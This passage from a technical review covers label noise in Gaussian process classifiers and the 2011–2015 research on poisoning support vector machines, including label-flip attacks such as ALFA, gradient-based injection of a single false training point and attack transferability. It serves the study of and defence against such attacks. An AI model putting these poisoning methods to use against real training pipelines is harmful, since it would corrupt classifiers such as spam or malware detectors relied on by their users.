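The flipping model is slightly less accurate than the standard classifier when few labels are wrong and somewhat more accurate when many are, which makes sense. But each test set had only about 107 cases, so the gain at 15 per cent is roughly one extra correct case per split. The gain is also smaller than the standard error of the standard classifier's result, 1.42 percentage points.

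Kim and Ghahramani point out that whether a point is an outlier depends on the complexity of the model. If the length-scale is short enough, the latent function can change sign around every mislabelled point, and then no label looks wrong. They fixed the length-scales in both experiments, which avoids this serious difficulty. A user who fits the length-scale to the same corrupted labels can only hope that the marginal likelihood is higher for a smoother function with a few label errors than for a very wiggly one that fits every label.

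### More than two classes

*Robust Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification* (Hernández-Lobato, Hernández-Lobato and Dupont, 2011) extended the idea to any number of classes. The model has one latent function per class, and the predicted class is the one whose function is largest. Each training point i also has a hidden indicator zᵢ. The label follows this rule if zᵢ = 0. If zᵢ = 1, it is drawn at random from all l classes and carries no information about the latent functions. The likelihood of a point is therefore 1 or 0 when zᵢ = 0, and 1/l when zᵢ = 1, so it depends on the number of errors but not on how far each one lies from a boundary.

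The unknown fraction of points with zᵢ = 1 has a beta prior with parameters 1 and 9, whose mean is 0.1. A randomly drawn label is sometimes correct, so with three classes a fraction of 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of 0.067.

Exact inference is again impossible, so Hernández-Lobato and colleagues use EP to approximate the joint posterior by a product of a Gaussian for each latent function, a separate probability for each indicator and a beta distribution for the fraction. The algorithm always seemed to converge when they moved only halfway towards each update. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes and the cube of the number of training points, so they chose small datasets. Besides class predictions, the method returns the probability that each training label is an outlier.

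They compared it with two alternatives. One was a standard multi-class GP classifier that models all errors as Gaussian noise on the latent functions. The other replaced the Gaussian processes with heavy-tailed processes, which put the heavy tails on the latent functions rather than the labels. The datasets were New Thyroid, Wine and SVMguide2, with three classes each, and Glass, with six. None had more than 319 examples. Over 100 random splits, they redrew the labels of 0, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training examples uniformly from all classes. At the highest level, about 13 per cent of the labels are actually wrong with three classes, and 17 per cent with six. The table gives the average accuracy per class, in per cent, for the flipping model and then the standard one.

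| Labels redrawn | New Thyroid | Wine | Glass | SVMguide2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 / 93.9 | 98.0 / 98.0 | 65.2 / 60.6 | 76.3 / 74.6 |
| 5% | 92.7 / 90.7 | 97.5 / 97.3 | 63.5 / 58.9 | 75.6 / 73.8 |
| 10% | 92.3 / 89.0 | 97.0 / 96.4 | 63.9 / 58.0 | 74.9 / 72.8 |
| 20% | 89.5 / 85.9 | 96.6 / 95.5 | 59.7 / 55.5 | 72.8 / 71.4 |

The flipping model was at least as accurate as the standard model in every comparison. The differences were statistically significant except on New Thyroid with clean labels and on Wine with label noise below 20 per cent. The heavy-tailed processes came last in all 16 comparisons. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues suggest that the Laplace approximation used to fit them may be the cause.

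The advantage clearly grew with the number of redrawn labels only on New Thyroid and Wine. It shrank slightly on SVMguide2 and on Glass, where it was 4.6 points with no added noise and 4.2 with the most. Something other than the injected errors must explain most of the gain on those two datasets. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues take the result on Glass as a sign that the original data contained outliers.

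A fit to the whole Glass dataset gave seven examples an outlier probability above one half, ranging from 0.51 to 1.00. When these examples were in the test set, the flipping model always misclassified them, and the other two methods nearly always did. This confirms that the seven are hard to predict, but not that their labels are wrong. A correctly labelled but unusual piece of glass would produce the same result, and nobody had checked the labels independently.

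### Flip rates in later classifiers

Flipping likelihoods have since become routine in large GP classifiers, often for a different purpose. Liu and colleagues include a flip probability of about 0.001 in models that they train on up to two million points. They do so primarily because their training objective averages the log likelihood over a Gaussian, and without a small floor on the likelihood that average would be minus infinity. They also mention some robustness to outliers, but with a flip probability of 0.001 each error adds a loss of 6.9 nats, more than the logistic link gives at a latent value of 5. A user who expects several per cent of the labels to be wrong should raise the value or learn it.

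Errors in the inputs can cause similar problems. In *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs*, Villacampa-Calvo, Zaldívar and colleagues (2020) keep a flip probability for the labels and also treat the true inputs as unknown. They were motivated by space telescope measurements of gamma-ray sources, whose errors astronomers can often quantify. Modelling the input noise left the classification error about the same but gave better predictive probabilities. Flipped labels and mismeasured inputs are hard to distinguish far from a class boundary, because either can put a label among points of another class.

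Accuracy on the known classes can also understate the damage from label noise. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, tested a classifier designed to abstain when an input belongs to none of the classes in its training set. When the classifier was built on random forests, the first 10 per cent of label noise sharply reduced how often it abstained on such inputs, even though its prediction sets for inputs from known classes still mostly contained the right class.

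### What random flips do to a kernel prediction

Models without any allowance for wrong labels often cope with random errors better than one might expect. Kernel ridge regression on labels of ±1 shows why. With the inputs and hyperparameters fixed, its prediction is Σ aᵢyᵢ, and the weights aᵢ don't depend on the labels. Flip each label independently with probability p. The expected value of a label is then (1 − p)yᵢ − pyᵢ = (1 − 2p)yᵢ, and the expected prediction is

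(1 − 2p) Σ aᵢyᵢ

The average prediction shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign as long as p, the probability that a label is flipped, is below one half. The variance of the prediction is 4p(1 − p) Σ aᵢ², which is small when the weights aᵢ are spread over many points.

If a training set has 100 points, all with true label +1, and a model gives the 15 nearest to a test input a weight of 1/15 each and the rest zero, the clean prediction is 1. Flipping each label at random with probability 0.1 lowers the prediction to 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The predicted class changes only if at least eight of the 15 labels are wrong, which happens about once in 30,000 trials. At a flip rate of 0.4, the average prediction is 0.2 and the class is wrong 21 per cent of the time, so a reliable prediction would need more neighbours.

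Class-dependent errors are worse, because they don't cancel. Write ρ₊ for the probability that a true +1 becomes −1 and ρ₋ for the reverse. The expected prediction is then

(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) Σ aᵢyᵢ + (ρ₋ − ρ₊) Σ aᵢ

The second term shifts every prediction towards one class. If annotators miss 40 per cent of the patients with a disease but never diagnose a healthy person, and the weights sum to 1, the classifier reports the disease only where the clean prediction would have exceeded 0.67. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove this shift.

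### Which losses tolerate wrong labels?

Learning theorists asked the same question about loss functions in general. They call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising its expected value on noisy labels gives a classifier with the same accuracy on clean data as minimising it on clean labels. With symmetric flips at rate p, the expected loss at a point with true label y is

(1 − 2p) L(f, y) + p [L(f, y) + L(f, −y)]

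If the sum in brackets is the same for every f, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same for any p below one half. The 0-1 loss, which counts misclassifications, satisfies this condition because any prediction is wrong for exactly one of the two possible labels. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015), in *Making risk minimization tolerant to label noise*, prove that the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses are also tolerant. None of these losses is convex, which makes them hard to minimise.

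The negative logarithm of Kim and Ghahramani's flipping likelihood passes the same test because it equals the 0-1 loss multiplied by log((1 − e)/e), plus a constant. Their likelihood is therefore closely related to the tolerant losses of learning theory. In practice, the assumed e does not have to match the true flip rate for the expected loss to favour the right classifier, but e still determines how much weight the data get relative to the GP prior.

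For the squared loss, the sum in brackets is 2 + 2f². This penalises large predictions and produces the shrinkage by 1 − 2p found above, so the squared loss tolerates symmetric flips even though its sum is not constant. The SVM's hinge loss does not tolerate these flips. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) cite Manwani and Sastry's 2013 analysis for the conclusion that SVMs are not robust even to uniform label noise.

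A small example shows how the hinge loss fails under random labelling errors. In it, 40 per cent of the data are at (1, 0) and 50 per cent at (0, 1), both in class +1, and the remaining 10 per cent are at (1, −0.5) in class −1. The classifiers are linear, of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no penalty on the weights. On clean labels, the weights (1, 4) classify everything correctly with zero hinge loss. If each label flips with probability 0.1, the expected hinge loss is smallest at the weights (1, 1), which put the third group in the wrong class. Classifying that group correctly requires w₂ to be more than twice w₁, but the loss from flipped labels at (0, 1) grows with w₂.

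However, tolerance means only that noise makes the classification no worse. On the same data, the squared loss is tolerant even though it misclassifies the third group with or without the flips.

The hinge loss also fails because the choice of classifiers is limited. If f can take any value at each input separately, the hinge loss is smallest when f has the sign of the more frequent label, and symmetric flips don't change which label that is. An SVM with a squared exponential kernel and plenty of data comes close to this, so the negative result for SVMs doesn't contradict a positive one from the same year.

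The positive result is due to Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, who in 2013 gave two ways of adapting a loss to known flip rates. The first builds a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the true label. Requiring this for both classes gives two linear equations, and their solution is

L̃(f, y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) L(f, y) − ρᵧ L(f, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

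where ρᵧ is the flip rate of class y and ρ₋ᵧ that of the other class. For the squared loss, the correction simply changes the numbers that stand for the labels. In the disease example, a recorded +1 becomes 2.33 and a recorded −1 stays as it is. A patient with the disease then has an average recorded value of 0.6 × 2.33 − 0.4 = 1, as it should be. With symmetric flips the labels become ±1/(1 − 2p), which undoes the shrinkage and leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

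The correction amplifies the remaining noise. At a flip rate of 0.4 in both classes, the corrected labels are ±5, and the guarantees of Natarajan and colleagues weaken accordingly. The corrected loss is convex if the original loss has the same curvature for both labels, which is true of the squared, logistic and Huber losses but not the hinge loss.

Their second method therefore weights the two classes differently and keeps the hinge loss convex. Mistakes on recorded positives receive weight (1 + ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 and mistakes on recorded negatives receive (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, or 0.7 and 0.3 in the disease example. Practitioners already used SVMs with unequal weights, and Natarajan and colleagues proved that this weighting makes SVMs tolerant of class-dependent noise if the set of classifiers is rich enough. When the flip rates are equal, the weights are equal and the method is an ordinary SVM. Natarajan,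 Dhillon and colleagues (2018) later extended both methods to other performance measures.

The experiments were encouraging on easy problems. On banana, a two-dimensional benchmark, an ordinary kernel SVM achieved 90.8 per cent accuracy with clean labels, 90.6 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels flipped and 88.5 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. Results on six other benchmark datasets were more mixed. On a heart disease dataset, the corrected logistic loss scored 83.0 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels flipped but only 57.0 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. Always guessing the larger class would have scored about 56 per cent on the full dataset. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the corrected loss clearly beat that strategy on only two of the six datasets.

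In these tests, Natarajan and colleagues chose the flip rates, or the class weights, by cross-validation on the noisy labels instead of giving the algorithms the true flip rates, so the results reflect ordinary use fairly well. They also found that moderately wrong flip rates did little harm on average.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

All these results assume that errors occur independently. But Kolesnikov and Lampert (2015) point out in *Identifying Reliable Annotations for Large Scale Image Segmentation* that crowd workers make similar mistakes in all the images they handle, and that automatic labelling tools work better on some classes than on others.

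Suppose one annotator labelled all 15 neighbours in the earlier example, with a one in ten chance of having swapped the two classes on all of them. The average prediction is still 0.8, but the standard deviation rises from 0.15 to 0.6, and the chance of predicting the wrong class rises from one in 30,000 to one in ten. More labels from the same person would not reduce that chance.

If several people label the same item, a flipping likelihood can give each annotator a separate error rate. A label from an annotator with error rate e shifts the log-odds of the class by log((1 − e)/e). This shift is 2.9 for an error rate of 0.05 and 0.85 for a rate of 0.3, so one careful annotator outweighs three careless ones who choose the other class, but not four. The model combines these votes with evidence from neighbouring inputs, which a majority vote ignores.

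Labelling every item several times is expensive, especially for image segmentation, where annotators must mark which parts of an image belong to an object. Kolesnikov and Lampert therefore estimate reliability from a single annotation per image. They divide each image into small patches, treat the ±1 labels as regression values and give all patches from the same image a common noise variance. They set these variances and the kernel's hyperparameters jointly by maximising the marginal likelihood. Images whose labels conflict with those of similar patches elsewhere receive a high variance and so have little weight in the predictions.

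As a compromise, Kolesnikov and Lampert use one noise variance for all the patches in an image. They argue that a separate variance for every patch would overfit, and that a variance that changes smoothly with the input, as in the regression models with a second GP, would be unsuitable because two patches can look identical but come from annotators of very different quality. With a linear kernel on features from a neural network, their method handled more than 100,000 images and 16 million patches. They report that it identified unreliable annotations better than the alternatives they tried, and that this improved the segmentations. However, the method can only reduce the weight of a bad annotation. If an annotation swaps foreground and background, a large noise variance discards information that a flip rate close to 1 could recover.

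### Random and chosen flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip does far more damage than these error models allow for. In the example with 15 influential points among 100, random flips at a rate of 0.1 change about ten labels, usually including only one or two of the 15, and the prediction is about 0.8. An attacker can make all ten flips among the 15, which lowers the prediction to (5 − 10)/15 = −0.33. Eight flips among the 15 would be enough to change the class.

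More data widens the gap between random and chosen flips. With 10,000 training points and 1,500 equally weighted neighbours, random flips at the same 10% rate still give an average of 0.8, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.015. An attacker who flips 1,000 chosen labels, also 10% of the data, still brings the average down to −0.33.

Natarajan and colleagues mention deliberate corruption as one motivation for studying noisy labels, but their guarantees cover only independent flips, and they leave adversarial flips to future work. In kernel ridge regression with fixed weights, an attacker can easily find the flips that most reduce a positive prediction by choosing the labels with the largest contributions aᵢyᵢ. This search is much harder for an SVM because its weights are not fixed.

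## Attacks on the training data of support vector machines, 2011 to 2015

One flipped label can change every coefficient of a support vector machine, so an attacker has to work out how a corruption will change the trained model before choosing it. Researchers in Cagliari, Tübingen and Munich developed several ways to do this between 2011 and 2015. Earlier poisoning research had mostly dealt with spam filters and simple anomaly detectors.

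*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) considers attackers who can rarely edit a training database but can often add to it. It gives the example of honeypots, decoy computers that collect malware for training detectors and accept files from anyone. Attackers can also corrupt labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) mentions spam filters that learn from their users' reports, where an attacker needs only an ordinary email account to submit false reports.

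### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, write the attack on labels as one optimisation problem inside another. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, so that the recorded label becomes yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). The attacker chooses z to

maximise Σ L(y, f_z(x)) over a test set with correct labels,

where f_z is the function that minimises γ Σ L(yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖² over the training set,

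and Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B.

Here L is the loss, γ sets the weight of the training losses relative to roughness, B is the attacker's budget, and cᵢ is the amount of that budget used by flipping label i. If every cᵢ is 1, B is the number of flips allowed. For attacks that add points or move inputs, the attacker optimises over those points instead of z, and the learner's part stays the same.

A poisoning attacker alters the training data before the model is trained, so has to anticipate how the learner will respond. Evasion is simpler because the model is already fixed, and the attacker can follow the gradient of its output directly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that a poisoning attacker also needs to know how the trained model changes when the training data change.

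Attacks are easier to compute against SVMs than against most models because training an SVM is a convex problem, so the attacker can calculate exactly how the learner will respond to altered data. Goldblum and colleagues describe how later attacks on neural networks had to approximate this response. Choosing the most damaging changes to the data is still hard, even for SVMs, and researchers in this period solved that problem only approximately. Exact solutions for flipped labels came later, with the first exact certificates.

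All the attacks in this period were untargeted. Goldblum and colleagues date the first targeted attack on an SVM to 2017.

### Flipped labels and a corrected kernel

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, were the first to investigate label-flipping attacks on SVMs, and they also proposed a defence. Their attack, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later described it, generates many random sets of label flips, retrains the SVM on each and keeps the most harmful set. The random draws favour points that an SVM trained on the clean data classifies confidently. Such a point usually has a coefficient of zero, so it has no effect on the classifier until its label is flipped. It can then have a coefficient of up to C and pull the boundary towards itself.

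The draws are also more likely to produce label flips that reinforce each other. The attack picks a random boundary in feature space and tends to flip positive points on one side and negative points on the other. These errors all turn the SVM's boundary in the same direction, whereas the effects of independent flips would largely cancel.

The defence starts by assuming that each label flips independently at random with probability m. The recorded label is then sᵢyᵢ, where sᵢ is −1 with probability m and +1 otherwise, so sᵢ averages 1 − 2m. In the dual training problem, the labels appear only in the products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Because the flips are independent, sᵢsⱼ averages (1 − 2m)² for two different points, while sᵢ² is always 1. Averaging over the flips therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the matrix of these products by (1 − 2m)² and leaves the diagonal unchanged. The factor is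 0.64 when m = 0.1 and 0.04 when m = 0.4.

The corrected matrix for m = 0.1 is 0.64 times the original plus 0.36 times its diagonal, so the training problem stays convex and standard software can solve it. The correction spreads influence over more points. For example, suppose an SVM with no offset term and C = 10 is trained on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, all labelled +1, with the same kernel as before. The coefficients are 0.88, 0 and 0.88, because the outer points already classify the middle one correctly by more than the required margin. With the correction for m = 0.1, they become 0.78, 0.40 and 0.78.

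If the middle label is flipped to −1, the ordinary SVM fits the wrong label and gives the middle input a score of −1. The correction for m = 0.1 raises the score to −0.23, which still puts the input in the wrong class. The two outer labels outweigh the false one only if m is above about 0.21. The user has to choose m without knowing how many labels are wrong, and a value large enough to override a wrong label will also override a correct label with unusual neighbours.

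The derivation averages the training problem with the coefficients held fixed, although the learner would choose different coefficients for each set of flips. It also assumes that flips are independent and equally likely, but an attacker has no reason to flip labels that way. In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked an SVM that used this correction and found that it tolerated random errors but was still badly affected by chosen ones.

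A later comparison was less favourable, even for random errors. Weerasinghe and colleagues set m to 0.15 and averaged the test error over flip rates from 0 to 30 per cent, using six datasets and five ways of choosing the flips. The corrected SVM did worse than an ordinary one in 24 of the 30 comparisons, including all six with random flips. On Seismic, a dataset of vehicle sensor readings, random flips gave an average error of 25.5 per cent for the ordinary SVM and 37.0 per cent for the corrected one. Three of the six improvements came on one dataset of simulated radio traffic, where the correction reduced the average error under one strong attack from 41.2 to 33.4 per cent. Weerasinghe and colleagues were testing their own defence and kept m fixed while the true flip rate varied, so the correction may not have been at its best. Even so, these results make it hard to recommend as a general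 defence.

### Moving a single false point

In the 2012 attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, the attacker adds a point to the training set instead of flipping existing labels. The new point starts as a copy of a point from one class, with the other class's label. The attacker then moves the copy's input in small steps, each chosen to increase the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The hinge loss replaces the error rate because it changes smoothly almost everywhere, while the error rate jumps whenever a validation point crosses the boundary.

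To choose a step, the attacker needs to know how the whole SVM responds when the false point moves. The conditions that define an optimal SVM provide the answer. With an offset b, the SVM's score is f(x) = Σ yⱼαⱼk(xⱼ, x) + b, and each training point belongs to one of three groups:

| Group | Coefficient | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vectors | between 0 and C | yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 |
| Error support vectors | C | yᵢf(xᵢ) < 1 |
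| Reserve points | 0 | yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1 |

If the false point moves very slightly and no point changes group, the coefficients of the error support vectors stay at C and those of the reserve points stay at zero. Only the offset and the coefficients of the margin support vectors can adjust, and they must adjust so that yᵢf(xᵢ) remains exactly 1 at every margin support vector. The optimal solution also satisfies Σ yⱼαⱼ = 0. Differentiating these conditions gives

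Qₛₛ dα + yₛ db = −α_c dQₛ_c

yₛᵀ dα = 0

The subscript s stands for the margin support vectors and c for the false point. The matrix Q contains the products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and dQₛ_c is the change in the entries that link the false point to the margin support vectors. There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve for dα and db. The matrix on the left is the same whichever direction the false point moves, so the attacker can invert it once and compute the response to changes in all 784 pixels of an image.

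The false point affects each validation score directly, through its own kernel term, and indirectly, by changing the offset and the other coefficients. Summing these effects over the validation points with a positive hinge loss gives the gradient of the attacker's objective. Every term in the gradient is proportional to α_c, the false point's coefficient. If the false point moves to where the SVM classifies it correctly and beyond the margin, α_c and the gradient become zero, and the attack stops making progress.

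The method also works with non-linear kernels. A kernel corresponds to an inner product in a feature space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Earlier attacks found a harmful point in that space, but the attacker has to submit an actual input, and there may be no input that maps to that point. In the new attack, the false input enters the gradient only through derivatives of the kernel. For the kernel exp(−γd²), the derivative with respect to the false input x_c is 2γ(xᵢ − x_c)k(xᵢ, x_c), a direction in the original input space. The attacker can move the false input in that direction and always has an actual image or measurement to submit.

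The calculation is valid only while the three groups stay the same, which limits it to small movements. Biggio and colleagues therefore used a small fixed step size and updated the SVM after each step. The attacker's objective also has many local maxima, so the result depends on the starting point.

They first tested the attack in two dimensions, with 25 training points per class drawn from two Gaussians. To check where the attack ended up, they placed the false point at each location in turn, retrained, and plotted the whole error surface. With a squared exponential (RBF) kernel, the attack found the location with the highest classification error in the region. With a linear kernel, the loss kept growing as the point moved away, so they confined the point to a box, and it ended in a corner.

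The better-known test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they showed, adding a single image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack started from a mislabelled copy of a real image. Before it was altered, this copy had the effect of one ordinary labelling error, which raised the error rate much less. As the attack altered the images, they came to resemble the class of their false label. The lower part of the 7 straightened to look like a 1, and the bottom of the 9 became rounder, like an 8.

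These runs were favourable examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues explain in a 2014 book chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, that each was the best of five attempts from different starting points. The attack was still strong without restarts, but when results were averaged over random training sets, the attacker had to control at least 4 to 6 per cent of the training data, about five images instead of one, to reach the same error of 15 to 20 per cent.

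An effect this large is consistent with the bounded influence that Christmann and Steinwart proved for losses like the SVM's, because their bound is finite but too high to offer protection. If the kernel and the slope of the loss are at most 1, a prediction can move by at most 2ε/λ. For an SVM without an offset, λ corresponds to 1/(2nC), and replacing one of n points means ε = 1/n. The bound is then 4C, however large the training set is. With C = 1, a single point could move a score by up to 4, while a score of 1 is enough for a comfortable classification. For a linear kernel on 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the kernel value can be as high as 784, and the bound increases in proportion.

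### Searching for the worst flips

An attacker who flips labels has a finite but enormous number of options. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and measuring the effect of each choice requires training an SVM. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search for that case and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the training set grows. Adding the most harmful flip at each step is also unreliable, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore the effect of the others.

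The adversarial label flip attack (ALFA) looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly but the retrained one fits well. It minimises a new SVM's training objective on the corrupted labels minus the original SVM's loss on the same labels. To do this, ALFA includes every training point twice, once with each label, and gives the two copies weights that sum to 1. It then alternates between two easy steps. It trains an SVM with the current weights, then holds that SVM fixed and shifts weight to the flipped copies that lower the objective most, within the budget. The process usually converged in five to ten rounds and took about three seconds for 300 points. Finally, ALFA flips the labels of the points whose flipped copies have the largest weights.

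Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest the boundary and flipping those furthest from it. They measured the share of labels each method had to flip to raise the test error to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The table shows five of their ten datasets, with 200 training points and results averaged over 60 repetitions.

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest | RBF: ALFA |
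|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| acoustic | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| satimage | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, it had little advantage over flipping the points furthest from the boundary, needing fewer flips on five datasets and more on four. An attacker could therefore do nearly as well without optimisation. On dna, even random flips were slightly more efficient than ALFA. Flipping the points nearest the boundary was the least effective strategy on nearly every dataset, which suggests that annotators' mistakes do less harm when they are confined to difficult cases.

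On covtype, 13 random flips among 200 labels were enough to make the RBF classifier useless, but it seems to have been weak already, with an error of at least 35 per cent before the attack. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert argue that RBF classifiers are easier to attack because the training points lie further apart in the kernel's feature space, so each label has more effect. But a poorly chosen length-scale would also give each label too much effect. With the RBF kernel, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip rose with the size of the training set on nine of the ten datasets. On covtype it rose from 1.4 per cent with 100 points to 3.9 per cent with 300.

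In a 2015 study, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using cross-validation to choose C and the kernel's length-scale for each dataset. They also compared ALFA with three other heuristics. One, alfa-cr, lets the labels take values between −1 and +1 and calculates how the SVM responds from the same optimality conditions as the 2012 point attack. It follows the gradient and turns the labels that have moved furthest into complete flips, one at a time. Another, alfa-tilt, revises the 2011 attack. Like that attack, it draws random sets of flips, but it keeps the set that turns the boundary through the largest angle in feature space, using this angle as a substitute for the test error.

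The fourth heuristic, called correlated clusters, starts from single label flips and builds them into larger sets. It makes random changes to each set, retrains the SVM to measure the damage and keeps the most harmful sets. It takes far more computing time than the other heuristics, but it accounts for how flips interact and was often the most damaging.

The five datasets were dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice, with 500 training and 500 test points from each. When the attacker flipped 20 per cent of the labels, the four heuristics raised the error to close to 50 per cent on most datasets, while random, nearest and furthest flips barely raised it to 30 per cent. With the RBF kernel, correlated clusters raised the error to almost 50 per cent on dna and seismic. ALFA and alfa-tilt were about as effective on acoustic and ijcnn1 and took much less time. The attacks had similar effects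 with both kernels, so the particular weakness of RBF classifiers in the 2012 results may have come largely from their settings.

Flipping the labels of the furthest points worked well against linear SVMs but not against RBF ones. A linear boundary runs across the whole input space, so a wrong label far away can still tilt it, whereas an RBF classifier can bend around distant errors and leave the rest of the boundary mostly unchanged.

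These results are compatible with Christmann and Steinwart's advice to use bounded kernels, although Xiao, Biggio and colleagues remark that the results partly contradict it. A bounded kernel limits the damage from an extreme input, but an attacker who flips labels leaves the inputs unchanged and relies on the combined effect of many moderate influences.

Chosen flips also did more damage than random ones in later tests. Weerasinghe and colleagues used 1,500 MNIST images and found that the error of an undefended RBF classifier stayed at about 1 per cent when they flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. Chosen flips at the same rate raised the error by 28 percentage points with ALFA and by 33 with alfa-tilt. On this dataset, a test with only random flips would have made the classifier look much more secure than it was.

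### How much error can an attacker force?

The heuristics find damaging flips but do not show whether worse ones exist. Learning theorists have studied how much error is unavoidable for any learner. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite lower bounds on the test error of h/(1 − h) for random label noise and 2h for adversarial label noise, where h is the fraction of wrong labels. For h = 0.1, these bounds are 11 and 20 per cent.

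The adversarial bound has a short proof. Suppose that a share 2h of the data has the same input, and that the attacker flips half of the labels there. The training data then contain equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels at that input, whichever label is correct. The learner can only guess, however much training data it has, and a wrong guess misclassifies a share 2h of the test data.

The bound for random noise can't apply to labels that flip independently at a rate below one half, because the correct label is still the more common one at every input, and a learner with enough data can find it. The MNIST classifier trained with 30 per cent random flips had an error of about 1 per cent, whereas the formula gives 43 per cent. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues take the bound from Kearns and Li's work on malicious errors, where an adversary chooses the replacements for randomly selected examples.

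A similar argument gives the formula. If one input has probability p, correct examples of it make up a share (1 − h)p of the training data. The adversary uses the corrupted share h to add the same input with the wrong label. When p = h/(1 − h), the correct and wrong labels are equally common, and the learner again has to guess. The difference between the two bounds is therefore what the attacker gains by choosing which examples to corrupt.

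Both bounds describe the worst-case learning problem, so flipping 10 per cent of the labels in a particular dataset need not produce an error of 20 per cent. They also don't limit the error of a particular learner, and the SVMs in these experiments often did much worse than 2h. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, where 2h is 40 per cent, the best attacks raised the error to close to 50 per cent.

### Small training sets and well-informed attackers

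Most of these experiments used between 100 and 500 training points, partly because the attacks require a lot of retraining. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using heavily reduced versions of MNIST without comparing competing attacks. They ran four newer attacks against undefended linear SVMs on several benchmark datasets, adding false points equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, and took the most damaging result for each dataset.

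The error rose by less than 4 percentage points for MNIST 1 against 7, one of the pairs from the 2012 experiment. It rose by about 9 points for a set of dog and fish images, and by more than 30 for the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email. The four attacks performed similarly on most datasets, so the increase depended more on the dataset than on the choice of attack.

Suya and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the geometry of the data. Linear classifiers resist poisoning when the two classes lie far apart relative to their spread and the attacker has little freedom in placing false points. The digits 1 and 7 meet these conditions fairly well, but spam does not. The 2012 result is therefore weak evidence about digit recognition with a large training set, but the concern behind it was justified for spam filtering, one of the applications that had motivated the research.

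The attackers in the SVM experiments also knew the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. Biggio and colleagues defended this as a worst-case analysis and suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. Neither their 2014 chapter nor the 2015 study of label flips tested poisoning by an attacker who had only similar data.

In 2018, Demontis and colleagues tested whether poisoning designed against one model also works on others. Their attackers know how the target system represents its inputs but not its training data or type of classifier, and they cannot query it, so they design the false points against a substitute model. The experiments covered linear and RBF SVMs, logistic and ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Poisoning could transfer between different types of model, so keeping the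 data and the algorithm secret is not a dependable defence.

An attack transfers better if the gradients of the substitute and target models point in similar directions. Simple, strongly regularised substitutes tend to be the most useful, because a complex model has many local maxima that depend on its training set, and a false point that exploits one of them may have no effect on the target. Targets are more vulnerable if their loss changes steeply with the input, and stronger regularisation reduces that steepness. For an SVM this means a smaller C, which also lowers the 4C bound on the effect of one point.

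Control over labels is a more serious practical obstacle. The 2012 attack requires a 7 labelled as a 1 in the training set. Spammers can send any message they like, but if recipients do the labelling, spammers cannot make them mark it as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They also pointed out that turning a harmful set of features back into a working email or program can be difficult. Digit images do not have this problem because their pixels are the features.

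These papers offered few remedies. Data sanitisation, which removes suspicious points before training, already existed and later became a research area of its own. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues suggested replacing the hinge loss with a bounded one such as the ramp loss, which stops growing once a point is far enough on the wrong side of the decision boundary. As with Student-t noise, a distant false point would then have little or no influence on the model, but the training problem would no longer be convex.

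## Test-time attacks on Gaussian processes and how poisoning differs, 2017 to 2022

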